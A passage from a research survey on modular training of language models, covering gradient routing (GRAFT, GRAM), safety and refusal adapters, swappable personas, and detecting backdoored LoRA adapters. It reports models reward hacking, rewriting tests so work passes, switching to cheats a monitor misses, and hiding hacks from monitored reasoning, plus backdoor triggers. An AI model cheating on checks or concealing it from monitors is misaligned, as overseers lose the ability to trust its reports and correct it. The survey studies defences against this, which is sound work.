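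The agent was tiny, and its two goals were easy to separate. The method also requires the remaining module to act sensibly on its own, which Cloud and colleagues say won't always be true.

### Selective gradient masking

Blocking gradients at the activations has side effects. It changes the gradients of earlier layers, and it still lets the routed data update some of the matrices that it was meant to leave alone. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead compute all the gradients normally and then set those of the protected weights to zero. They call this selective gradient masking. It reserves a few neurons and attention heads in every layer for the knowledge they want to remove:

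| Training data | Change to the model's computation | Updates reserved parameters? | Updates the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| labelled as the target subject | none | yes | no |
| unlabelled | none | yes | yes |
| labelled as other subjects | reserved parameters set to zero | no | yes |

The last row prepares the model for the deletion, because part of its training takes place without the reserved parameters.

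Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. Biology made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. An automatic classifier labelled whole articles, so unlabelled articles could still contain some biology.

After the deletion, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture that was half biology. It needed 92 million biology tokens to match an ordinary model's error. A model that had unlearned biology by a conventional method, which scrambles its activations on the subject after training, needed only 13 million. Filtering the training data worked about as well as the deletion. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million tokens, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and earth science as well needed 92 million.

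Selective masking preserves related knowledge better than the stricter filter does. An ordinary model could have matched the masked model's performance on medicine, chemistry and earth science with 38% less computation, and the strictly filtered model's with 67% less. On general knowledge, the figure for masking was 5% or 6% (Shilov and colleagues report both). Filtering improved general knowledge for the same computation, because the model trained on other articles instead.

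### How strong is the evidence for absorption?

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption more directly in a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the remaining parameters. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the models tested had only 8 to 64 million parameters.

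Shilov and colleagues then checked which parameters unlabelled text would change. For each example, they divided the size of the gradient by the size of the weights, separately for the reserved parameters and the rest. Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved parameters than elsewhere, as expected under absorption. But the remaining parameters received gradients of similar size from both languages. They suggest that the direction of these gradients may matter as well as their size.

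English and Spanish are also probably easy to separate because their vocabularies are very different, whereas honest and dishonest solutions to a programming problem can be almost identical.

### Why a penalty can teach concealment

Removing a model's habit of cheating is closer to changing its values than removing its knowledge of biology is, because it changes what the model tends to do rather than what it knows. Developers usually try to remove such a habit with rewards and penalties. A monitor checks the model's answers for cheating, and the training program lowers the reward when the monitor finds any. The model can then raise its reward either by working honestly or by cheating in ways the monitor misses.

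*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Hacking-related words became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common.

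In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often. The pressure on the reasoning is therefore a likely cause of the model not mentioning them in the other run. That run was small and wasn't part of any production model.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, study a slightly different form of concealment, in which the model switches to a kind of cheating that the monitor can't recognise. One of their test environments asks simple questions, such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earns 1 point. On questions about colour, the faulty reward also gives 0.1 points for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite", up to 0.3. The monitor recognises every one of these words except "indeed". A penalty of 10 points for flagged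 answers has this effect:

| Answer | Reward | Does the monitor flag it? | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | no | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | yes | −8.9 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | no | 1.1 |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | yes | −9.9 |

With the penalty, "indeed" gives the best answer in the table, and the trained model used it consistently. Discarding the flagged answers from training also led to high rates of undetected cheating in six small environments of this kind.

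### GRAFT

Ward and colleagues use the monitor to decide which parameters an answer can change, and leave its reward alone. Their method is called GRAFT, for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning. It adds two adapters to every layer of a frozen model. RETAIN is meant to learn the wanted behaviour and FORGET the unwanted behaviour. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The model answers each question several times, with both adapters switched on.
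2. The program gives each answer its usual reward, and the monitor flags the cheating it recognises.
3. Flagged answers update only FORGET, with the gradient doubled. Unflagged answers update both adapters.
4. In a separate set of tasks, called the anchor environment, the model works with FORGET switched off, and the program updates only RETAIN.

When training ends, the developer deletes FORGET. The anchor tasks prepare the model for this, and ideally they offer no way to cheat.

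The doubling in step 3 lets the model learn flagged behaviour about as quickly as it would in ordinary training. An ordinary update would strengthen the behaviour through both adapters, so blocking one halves the effect. Without the doubling, the model would learn detected cheats more slowly than undetected ones, and the monitor would act as a mild penalty. Ward and colleagues also had to change the optimiser, the part of the program that sets the size of each step, because it would otherwise have rescaled the gradients and cancelled the doubling.

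GRAFT gives each adapter its own small set of neurons instead of using LoRA, which separated the behaviours less well in the researchers' tests. Two LoRA adapters on the same matrix add their updates together, like u and v in the toy model. If they were full rank, an unflagged answer would give both exactly the same gradient, so they would tend to learn the same things. For Qwen3-8B, GRAFT's two adapters together have about 57 million parameters, or 0.7% of the model's total.

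### What happens to the banana answers?

GRAFT builds on a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. An answer's advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of unflagged answers) / spread of all rewards

If the model gives the four answers in the table, the unflagged ones have a mean reward of 1.05. Before division by the spread, "yellow" has an advantage of −0.05 and "indeed yellow" has one of +0.05. Both answers update RETAIN, so this step pushes RETAIN slightly towards cheating. "Actually yellow" also gets +0.05 and "actually green" gets −0.95, but these two update only FORGET.

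GRAFT therefore has no direct way to keep an undetected cheat out of RETAIN. It depends on such cheats being rare, or on FORGET having already learned most of the same behaviour. The banana environment may make it fairly easy for FORGET to do so. "A banana is indeed actually yellow" earns 1.2 points, and the monitor flags it because of "actually", so FORGET can learn to say "indeed" from answers that contain both words. An undetected cheat that never appears alongside a detected one would be a harder test.

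### Results with Qwen3-8B

The main experiment used a number game. The model gets some numbers and a target, such as 44, 19, 35 and 98, and has to write an expression that reaches the target using each number once. It returns a file with its solution and another with the test that checks it. Because the reward depends only on whether the solution passes the returned test, the model can cheat in three ways:

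- replace the test with one that always passes
- remove the check that each number appears once
- change the problem to an easier one

The monitor recognises only the first kind. Before reinforcement learning, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B so that it would sometimes try to cheat, which it then did 4.7% of the time. The anchor tasks were ordinary programming problems from the LeetCode collection.

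With no intervention, the model replaced the test in most of its answers. With a penalty, it stopped replacing the test but removed the number check in about 26% of its answers. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced cheating without eliminating it, and with either method the model solved fewer problems than with GRAFT.

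Under GRAFT, the complete model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers. After the researchers deleted FORGET, the model cheated 1.6% of the time, counting every kind of cheating. In a version of the game that made cheating impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before reinforcement learning.

Two controls show what routing contributed. When Ward and colleagues trained both adapters on every answer and then deleted one, the model solved about as many problems but cheated about 22% of the time, so deleting an adapter isn't enough on its own to prevent cheating. When the model was trained only on the anchor tasks, it didn't learn to cheat, but it hardly improved at the number game.

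GRAFT's advantage was smaller when only half of the problems allowed cheating. Every method then reached about the same solve rate, and inoculation prompting limited cheating as well as GRAFT did. GRAFT may be less useful when many tasks can only be solved honestly.

### Does FORGET learn to cheat in general?

Ward and colleagues gave the trained model two other kinds of programming problem in much the same format. On LeetCode problems with an editable test, the complete model cheated in 39.6% of its answers, compared with 9.9% for the trained model without FORGET and 11.5% for the original model. The complete model mostly cheated by writing the visible test's expected results into its solution, which isn't possible in the number game, so FORGET had apparently learned something broader than replacing a test file.

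But this didn't hold for every format. In four out of five variants with less familiar prompts, the complete model cheated about as often as the original, and deleting FORGET lowered performance by 3 to 7 points. FORGET had evidently also learned something useful, and its tendency to cheat depended partly on how the task was presented.

### Imitating solutions that include cheating

Ward and colleagues also used GRAFT to train Qwen3-32B on other models' attempts at long programming tasks. Half of the attempts involved cheating, and a fifth of those had labels. The labelled attempts updated only FORGET. Almost all the others updated both adapters, and a random 1% served as anchor examples. The researchers then tested the model on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt to look for ways to cheat.

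With that prompt, the model trained with GRAFT never cheated. The untrained model cheated about 30% of the time, and so did a model trained only on perfectly filtered, honest attempts. The GRAFT model solved as many tasks as the model trained on filtered attempts. When two adapters were trained without routing and one was deleted, the model cheated about 80% of the time.

The frozen original model already cheated 30% of the time with this prompt, so GRAFT did more than keep the model from learning to cheat. RETAIN must have learned to counteract the existing tendency. It may have done so because it had to compensate for FORGET's push towards cheating while the model trained on honest examples, as seems to happen with preventative steering, but nobody has tested this explanation for GRAFT. Ward and colleagues also point out that ignoring an instruction to cheat isn't always desirable, because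 it means ignoring the user.

The results without the prompt were less clear. Cheating was below about 5% for nearly every method, and the version without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT. Each method had only one training run. The labels also covered a random sample of the cheating, whereas a real monitor tends to miss particular kinds.

### Three ways it might work

Ward and colleagues propose three mechanisms that could keep undetected cheating out of RETAIN:

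- **Less exploration.** A model that already earns a high reward from a detected cheat gains little by trying another. It therefore produces fewer undetected cheats to learn from.
- **Inoculation.** What FORGET learns from detected cheats also makes undetected ones more likely, so they come with less error and cause smaller updates.
- **Absorption.** FORGET already contains features for cheating, and an undetected cheat strengthens those features instead of creating new ones in RETAIN.

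This definition of absorption is narrower than Cloud and colleagues' definition, which includes the reduction in error. The toy model with u and v shows only inoculation. Its unlabelled examples have little error left to correct, but their updates still split equally between the two weights.

Less exploration could explain the number game result, where the undetectable cheats never became common. It can't explain the Qwen3-32B results, because that model learned from a fixed set of attempts. It also can't explain the results in some of the small environments, where the model kept producing undetectable cheats throughout training. In the Qwen3-32B experiment, GRAFT did better than an inoculation adapter trained in advance on the labelled attempts, so inoculation by a fixed adapter is probably not the whole explanation.

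The evidence for absorption is weak. When Ward and colleagues measured gradients in small environments, they didn't find the strong separation between adapters that Shilov and colleagues had seen with English and Spanish. Much of GRAFT's success may therefore depend on the model finding a visible cheat early and sticking with it. That success would be much less reassuring if a hidden cheat earned a larger reward.

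### When does GRAFT fail?

In the six small environments, which used a model with 135 million parameters, GRAFT left less cheating than any other method tested, but the model often learned the intended task less well than it did with a penalty. These environments were too simple for separate anchor tasks, so the anchor training used the same questions with a penalty for flagged answers. GRAFT was therefore tested with a small amount of the penalty it was meant to replace.

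GRAFT often reduced cheating considerably even when the monitor flagged only one in ten of the cheats it could recognise. The kinds of cheat the monitor could recognise mattered more. In three environments, Ward and colleagues swapped which cheats were visible to the monitor and which were hidden. GRAFT still worked in two of them, but in the third, an addition task, the final model cheated about 60% of the time. Most of the original model's cheats in that task were of the kind hidden by the swap.

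GRAFT can also fail by letting the model cheat every time, which leaves no honest behaviour to reward. In one version of a sorting task, the model learned to always copy the unsorted list and never produced a correctly sorted one. A penalty did slightly better because it gave the model a reason to try honest answers. A developer could combine the two methods, for instance by penalising what one monitor detects and routing what another detects, but even a partial penalty brings back some incentive to evade the monitor.

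Unflagged answers update both adapters, so FORGET can also learn useful skills, which are lost when it is removed. Anchor training should limit this loss. Omitting it made no significant difference in the number game, but in two of the six small environments, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero without it, and in another it fell below the original model's level. Developers may find it hard to get realistic anchor tasks that they know have no loopholes.

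All the monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments followed simple rules with known blind spots. Developers would more likely use another language model as the monitor, and its mistakes would be harder to predict. Ward and colleagues also chose environments where a penalty leads to undetected cheating, so their results don't show how often this happens in practice. They tested only single answers in reinforcement learning and used no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

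### Can it work without labels?

GRAFT still needs a monitor that recognises some of the cheating. Ward and colleagues mention a blog post whose author tried to replace the monitor with a steering vector. The vector was the average difference between a model's activations on cheating and honest solutions, computed from about 20 pairs written for the purpose. The post describes two ways of using the vector, and neither reliably replaced the monitor.

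One idea was to route each answer according to how well it matched the vector. In an early set-up on Qwen3-4B, this reduced cheating from 32% to zero, but a vector for the difference between vampires and werewolves did just as well. The training batches included ready-made cheating solutions, added to save time, and almost any meaningful direction could separate these from the model's own attempts. When the model produced all the solutions itself, none of the label-free vectors could identify cheating accurately enough for routing.

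The other idea was to use the vector only to choose starting values for two LoRA adapters, so that one would tend to learn cheating from the beginning. Training then ran without any routing. The complete model cheated on 52.9% of problems, and deleting the adapter meant for cheating lowered this to 19.5%. Swapping the adapters' starting values gave nearly the same final rate, 22%. The test used only 32 problems, so the difference between 19.5% and 22% could easily be chance, and much of the reduction may come from deleting half of what the model had learned.

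## Can value modules be combined and exchanged?

GRAFT trains its two adapters together, and the developer then just deletes one of them. A more ambitious hope is that developers could replace one set of values with another, or switch on several at once.

### A goal as a replaceable part

The boldest version of this idea is "Just Retarget the Search", from John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). It applies to an AI system that has a general search process, which takes any goal and looks for plans to reach it, and an internal concept of something like human values or what the user intends. Researchers with very good tools for reading networks could find both and set the concept as the search's goal. They would still have to choose the right goal, but they wouldn't have to train the system to adopt it. Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough for a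 superintelligence, because a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

This works only if the network keeps its goal separate from the abilities that serve it, and several commenters doubted that it would. One gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised shortcuts for judging whether a move is likely to win. If someone changed its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but the shortcuts would no longer help and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Another objection was that a system may do most of its work in generating a few plans, so changing the goal used to choose among them might achieve little.

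Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance, ignoring walls, is a useful estimate of how far away any destination is. He also pointed out that people apply the same general abilities to whatever their job requires, from finding housing at short notice to moderating a debate.

Adapters don't allow such a neat exchange. They change a model's calculations, often in many layers at once, so there is no single place where a developer could swap in a different goal.

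### Why adding adapters is not adding behaviours

When two adapters modify the same weight matrix, its output is exactly the original output plus the change from each adapter. But the network then passes this output through nonlinear steps.

Two adapters together can make a model do something that neither makes it do alone. For example, suppose a unit fires only when its input is above zero, and on some prompt its input is −1. Each adapter adds 0.6. With either one attached, the input is −0.4 and the unit doesn't fire, so testing each adapter separately would miss the effect. With both attached, the input is +0.2 and the unit fires.

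Training the adapters to write in orthogonal directions doesn't prevent this. If one adapter adds (0.6, 0) and the other adds (0, 0.6), a unit in the next layer that sums the two coordinates still receives 1.2.

Even without thresholds, the effects of adapters can fail to add up when a network has several layers. For example, a network might have two layers that each multiply their input by 1, and two adapters might each add 0.5 to both multipliers. For an input of 1, the output is 1 without adapters, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 with one adapter, and 2 × 2 = 4 with both. One adapter therefore adds 1.25, but both together add 3 instead of the expected 2.5. The extra 0.5 arises because each adapter in the second layer acts on activations that the other has changed in the first. If the adapters were trained separately, their training didn't include such activations.

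How much this matters depends on how often the modules act on the same input and whether they were trained to work together.

### GRAM, a model with exchangeable knowledge

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) provides the best measurements of exchangeable modules. The paper, by researchers at AE Studio working with Anthropic, presents a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Its modules hold knowledge, not values. A provider could use them to give a vetted biosecurity laboratory a model with knowledge of virology, and everyone else the same model without it.

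GRAM keeps one large MLP in each layer, the core, and adds a small MLP for every restricted subject. The layer computes

h_out = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

where E₁ is the core, the other Es are the small modules, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The outputs simply add up, as they do with adapters, so this formula alone doesn't protect the modules from interfering with each other. The training rule matters more:

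| Training text | Parts switched on | Parts updated |
|---|---|---|
| virology | core and virology module | virology module always, core some of the time |
| general | core, sometimes with one random module | everything switched on |
| unlabelled | core and every module | everything |

The shared parts of the network, such as attention, follow the same rule as the core. In the experiments on real subjects, restricted text had a 50% chance of updating the core, and general text had a 20% chance of switching on a random module.

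Roland and colleagues score a model by comparing it with an ordinary one trained on all the data. A score of 1 means the model predicts text as well as the ordinary model, and 0.5 means it does as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. A good model scores close to 1 on subjects that are switched on and much lower on those switched off.

The first test of GRAM used a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with a module for each of four topics. One test story began with a boy, Samuel, waking to a strange whirring noise. The model continued with a small glowing alien when the module for aliens was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. Scores averaged 0.95 for topics whose modules were on and 0.77 for topics whose modules were off. Separate models trained on filtered data scored 0.96 and 0.78. The scores for missing topics are fairly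 high because a model can predict much of any children's story without knowing its topic.

This small model's score on general stories also depended on how often general text switched on a module during training. When it never did, the model scored 0.98 with every module off, but only 0.87 with one on. When it always did, the core came to depend on having a module on and scored 0.79 without one. At intermediate settings the score was about 0.93 either way. Switching on a module can therefore lower the score on general text if the rest of the network hasn't learned to work with it.

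### One training run instead of five

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Roland and colleagues trained the models on about 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million on each subject. They compared five versions, one with general knowledge only and four with one subject added. GRAM produces all five from one training run, with a fifth of the computation needed for data filtering, which requires a separate run for each version. The saving would grow with the number of versions.

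GRAM closely matched the filtered models in both the knowledge they kept and the knowledge they lacked. It also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with about half a million tokens of further training, which mostly undid a conventional unlearning method.

LoRA did about as well in this test. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text, froze it, and trained an adapter for each subject, all within the same budget. The adapters had a rank of about 128, which is not especially small, and as many parameters as GRAM's modules.

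The results held across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the two largest had only one run each. As the models grew, those with the virology module off fell further behind the ordinary model on virology. Roland and colleagues caution that this is a relative measure. Even with the module off, the larger models still predicted virology texts better than the smaller ones did.

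GRAM removed knowledge better than filtering and LoRA when half the training data had no labels. In a model with 400 million parameters, it scored 0.60 on removed knowledge, where lower is better, against 0.85 for both other methods. Those methods had to treat unlabelled virology as general text, while GRAM's modules could learn from it, and Roland and colleagues credit absorption for the difference. GRAM scored slightly worse on general text (0.96 against 0.99). The researchers also had to shrink its modules to about an eighth of their usual relative size to get a good result, so the same design may not be best for both situations. The missing labels were also random, which is unrealistic, as it was in GRAFT's test on Qwen3-32B.

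### Switching several modules on

Four modules can be switched on or off in sixteen combinations. Roland and colleagues compared virology alone with all four subjects together. GRAM's virology score stayed about the same, even though training on labelled data had never switched on more than one module at a time. Adding the four LoRA adapters together made the model worse in every category.

It is not yet known why GRAM's modules combine better than the LoRA adapters. Training on general text may help, because it lets GRAM's core and modules adapt to each other, whereas the LoRA adapters' base model is frozen and can't adapt to them. But this can't be the whole reason, because GRAM's modules aren't trained in combination with one another either.

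Knowledge may also be easier to combine than values. When Roland and colleagues switched off the virology module, the error on a sentence about a herpes virus rose mostly on specialised words such as "latency" and "viral", and hardly at all on the rest. The nuclear physics module presumably contributes little to such a sentence, so it has little chance to conflict with the virology module. Honesty and kindness can both affect every word of the same answer, and they sometimes conflict. There is also no separate body of "honesty text" to route to a module, as there is for virology.

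Developers teach most values after pre-training, but nobody has tested how GRAM interacts with post-training. Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text. They say that instruction training or reinforcement learning could strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic had not applied GRAM to its production models when the work was published.

### One safety adapter for many tasks

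Modules that deal with refusals are closer to values. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) combine a safety adapter with a model fine-tuned for another task. They make the adapter once for each base model and reuse it every time someone fine-tunes that model.

To make the adapter, they weaken the safety of a copy of the model, then train LoRA matrices in every layer of the copy to restore the original's responses to harmful requests. They keep the layers where harmful prompts produce the largest activations relative to harmless ones. The adapted weights in a chosen layer are then

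W′ = W_task + αΔW_safe

where W_task comes from the fine-tuned model and ΔW_safe never changes. For each new task, a little further training adjusts only α, a single number per layer.

The safety adapter was tested on five models, each fine-tuned separately for four tasks such as sorting news articles by topic. Fine-tuning raised average attack success from 32.21% to 39.91%, and the adapter cut it to 28.44%. Task accuracy was almost unchanged, at 90.12% with the adapter and 90.06% without it. The benefit ranged from 21.5 percentage points on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 4.4 points on Llama-3-8B.

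Most of the adapter carries over without adjustment. On Qwen2.5-7B, leaving every α at 1 raised attack success by only 1 to 1.6 points and lowered accuracy by less than a point. This is good evidence that the adapter can be reused, but the transfer works only between models with the same architecture, so a Llama user can't use the Qwen adapter.

The absolute figures are much less certain. A classifier trained on BeaverTails classified about 43% of attacks as successful against the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and about 32% with the safety adapter. A newer language model, given 2,400 answers produced without the adapter and 2,400 produced with it, classified 80 and 11 as successful attacks, respectively. Both evaluations found that the adapter helps, but they differ widely on how unsafe the models were without it. Accuracy on classification tasks also doesn't show whether the adapter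 causes needless refusals, which Wang and colleagues advise checking before any high-risk use.

### Switching on several kinds of refusal

Different users may need different rules. In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built modules for five subjects that a provider might want to keep from children: addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex. They chose requests that ordinary chatbots answer, so that the modules would have to add new refusals instead of relying on existing ones.

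Each module consists of a few control tokens, which are learned vectors placed in front of the prompt as if they were words. The model stays frozen. With five tokens for each subject, a module for Llama-3.1-8B has only 20,480 trainable numbers. To switch on several rules, the provider puts all their tokens in front of the prompt.

The table shows the percentage of requests on the restricted subjects that the model correctly refused and, in brackets, the percentage of other requests that it needlessly refused.

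| Subjects switched on | Written instruction | LoRA adapter | Control tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7 (10.2) | 99.4 (7.3) | 99.8 (4.3) |
| 2 | 62.0 (13.6) | 99.5 (6.6) | 99.8 (4.3) |
| 3 | 51.7 (11.2) | 98.3 (6.3) | 100.0 (2.0) |
| 4 | 44.5 (13.9) | 98.9 (6.1) | 100.0 (1.8) |

The control tokens combined with almost no loss, and the model's general knowledge score on MMLU stayed within 0.1 points of the original 55.2%. But this worked only because Peng and colleagues had trained the sets of tokens together. When they trained each set separately and then combined them, refusals became much less reliable. One set tended to suppress the others, a kind of interference that tests of single modules can't detect.

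Five subjects give 30 combinations of up to four, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of subjects. MOSAIC limits the training needed by fixing a total amount for each size of combination and dividing it among the combinations of that size. Training also penalises any shift in the model's answers to unrelated requests, measured by the KL divergence between its predictions with and without the tokens.

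Peng and colleagues could add one or two new subjects later without retraining the old tokens, and the model still refused more than 99% of the restricted requests. One developer can therefore extend the system, but this isn't evidence that modules trained independently by two developers would work together.

The task was also a fairly easy test of combining modules, because every module produces the same behaviour, a standard refusal, so even when two rules apply to a request, they never call for opposite answers. The same is true of Mou and colleagues' successive safety patches.

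### Choosing a module instead of adding several

A developer can avoid interference by using only one module at a time. In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) trained six adapters for IBM's Granite models, each to correct one kind of harm, such as social bias, profanity or violence. After the model writes an answer, a seventh adapter, the router, classifies any harm in it and switches on the matching adapter, which rewrites the answer.

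The adapters use a version of LoRA that changes the model's calculations only after a special sequence of tokens. They can therefore reuse the stored results of earlier calculations, which makes switching between adapters fast even in long conversations.

The router scored above 80% on three test datasets, using a measure that counts both missed harms and false alarms. The benefit of the separate, specialised adapters was less clear. Ordinary Granite models did about as well without them when other language models compared the corrected answers with the harmful originals.

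Routing avoids the problem of adding modules, but it applies only one correction to an answer that is both violent and prejudiced. Campbell and colleagues leave combining several corrections to future work. Adding an adapter also requires retraining the router, so the parts are not fully independent.

### Relaxing refusals for authorised users

By contrast, each adapter in Tan, Song and colleagues' *PALETTE* (2026) relaxes refusals in one professional field for users, such as vaccine researchers, whose credentials the provider has checked. The provider keeps the adapters on its own servers and loads only those that a user is entitled to. If a user is authorised in several fields, it adds the matching adapters together.

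Adding adapters together might work because each is trained to change as little as possible outside its own field. If each had no effect elsewhere, their sum would do just what the separate adapters do. Tan and colleagues report that merging adapters gives control over several fields without further training, and that single adapters barely affect general ability.

However, the separation between fields is imperfect. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter for one scientific field also lowered the refusal rate in a neighbouring one from 93% to 75%. Even small side effects could matter when a provider adds several adapters, as in the threshold example. A provider would therefore need to test each combination on unauthorised fields as well as authorised ones.

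### Exchanging a whole character

Few projects have made separate modules for anything as broad as a character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained 11 personas for each of three open models. Some are mainly stylistic, such as "sarcastic" or "poetic". Others are closer to values, such as a deliberately harmful persona, a "loving" one, and one that puts humanity's flourishing first.

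Maiya and colleagues first wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each persona. A larger model played the persona, and they trained a smaller model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. They then trained the smaller model on 10,000 reflections it wrote about its new character and 2,000 conversations it had with itself. Each stage produced a rank-64 LoRA adapter, and they merged the two into one for release.

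Each persona is therefore a separate adapter that a user can exchange for another, but each is a complete character. The merge combines two stages of training for the same persona, and the experiments used one persona at a time, so this isn't evidence that one could add "loving" to "humorous" and get both.

One of their tests does show an exchange in the middle of a conversation. The original model answered a question, and the version with the persona then had to respond to "Tell me more". A classifier's score for recognising the persona from that second answer was 0.95 out of 1 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. Without the training on reflections and conversations, the scores were 0.79, 0.84 and 0.66, because the models more often returned to the style of the first answer.

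Maiya and colleagues conclude that the personas, apart from the harmful one, have little or no effect on ability. That is mostly right, but the "flourishing" persona lowered Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, from 54.7% to 47.9%, far more than the margin of error. This drop is awkward because the persona is supposed to tell people hard truths. The same adapter raised Qwen's score on a test of commonsense reasoning by more than ten points.

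Developers can give different models much the same character by reusing the written statements, but each model needs its own adapter. Before training, the three models ranked about 150 character traits rather differently, with an average correlation of 0.44 between their rankings. After training on the "loving" persona, the correlation was 0.87.

### Exchanging whole models

Feng and colleagues' *Modular Pluralism* (2024) uses whole models as the exchangeable parts, without combining their parameters. As Peng and colleagues describe it, a base language model works with a set of specialised "community models", which interact in different ways to represent different values.

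Each model keeps its own weights and activations, so adding another model can't push any of its units over a threshold. Zheng and colleagues' VISPA gets some of the same protection with a single model by writing a separate answer for each value and then combining the answers. Both approaches need extra computation because the system has to produce several outputs to give one answer. The values can also still disagree, and something has to settle those disagreements. If the base model does this, its own values are likely to influence which communities prevail.

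## Do separate modules help oversight or create new ways to fail?

Even modules that interfere with one another might be worth having if they made a model easier to oversee. An overseer could inspect a value module on its own, compare the model with and without it, and remove it if it proved faulty. Of these three, researchers have tested inspection the most.

### Can a module's weights show what it does?

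An adapter is a small file that a program can analyse without running the model. Soligo and colleagues partly interpreted nine rank-1 adapters this way. Most work on larger adapters looks for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so a check that needs only the weights would be useful.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. For every adapter, they computed 20 numbers from the attention matrices of one layer, such as the largest singular value as a share of the total. Backdoored adapters tended to concentrate their update in fewer directions. On each model, the classifier correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters in the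 test. However, it was trained on 500 labelled adapters for that model, and the test backdoors used the same two kinds of trigger as the training ones. The test also assumed that the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector.

Such detectors can stop working when the model changes. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) measured this by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored adapter a higher score than a random clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. One statistic of the weights reached 1.00 on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 on one with 7 billion, where the random start of training affected the statistic more than the backdoor did. Even on the smaller model, a threshold set for rank-16 adapters missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32, though this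 is easy to fix because an adapter's rank is known. A behavioural test, which runs the model on a varied set of prompts, worked on the larger model without adjustment.

Being able to tell from an adapter's weights what it was trained to do would be even more useful. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Healthy adapters came from ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. Altered adapters came from direct preference optimisation with the preferences reversed, which taught the model to prefer either the more harmful or the less helpful answer. A classifier given only the weights separated healthy adapters from altered ones perfectly, and also separated harmful ones from unhelpful ones.

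The first of these results may be partly due to the training method, which was different for the healthy adapters. The comparison of harmful with unhelpful adapters avoids this problem, but its test set had only five adapters. The preference-trained adapters also shared a random seed, so those with the same objective may have been little more than checkpoints from one training run.

Paul's detector failed completely on adapters built from steering vectors, rating every one of them healthier than every preference-trained adapter (an AUC of 0.00). The steering-vector adapters left the model unable to write coherent text, so it isn't clear whether the detector would fail in the same way on working adapters made by another method.

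The detector's scores were somewhat related to behaviour. Models with harmful adapters answered 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for models with healthy adapters. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the detector's score and the share of requests answered was 0.72, but this mostly reflects the gap between healthy and altered adapters. The unhelpful adapters also got high scores, although models with them answered only 15.3% of harmful requests. A high score is therefore better evidence of an unusual change to the weights than of a dangerous model.

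### Does inspection need a separate module?

Some methods work on any fine-tuned model, as long as the original weights are available. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones for two matrices in each layer and take the 20 strongest directions of each difference. During use, a monitor compares the model's activations with these directions and flags any input that falls outside the range seen in ordinary conversations.

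Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine kinds of backdoored model, some made with LoRA and some with full fine-tuning. For eight of them, it flagged 93% to 100% of the answers to prompts with the trigger and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. For the ninth, it flagged only 67%, probably because the trigger words were common in the ordinary conversations. In three other models, which had been trained to forget certain material, the monitor flagged between 36% and 95% of questions about that material.

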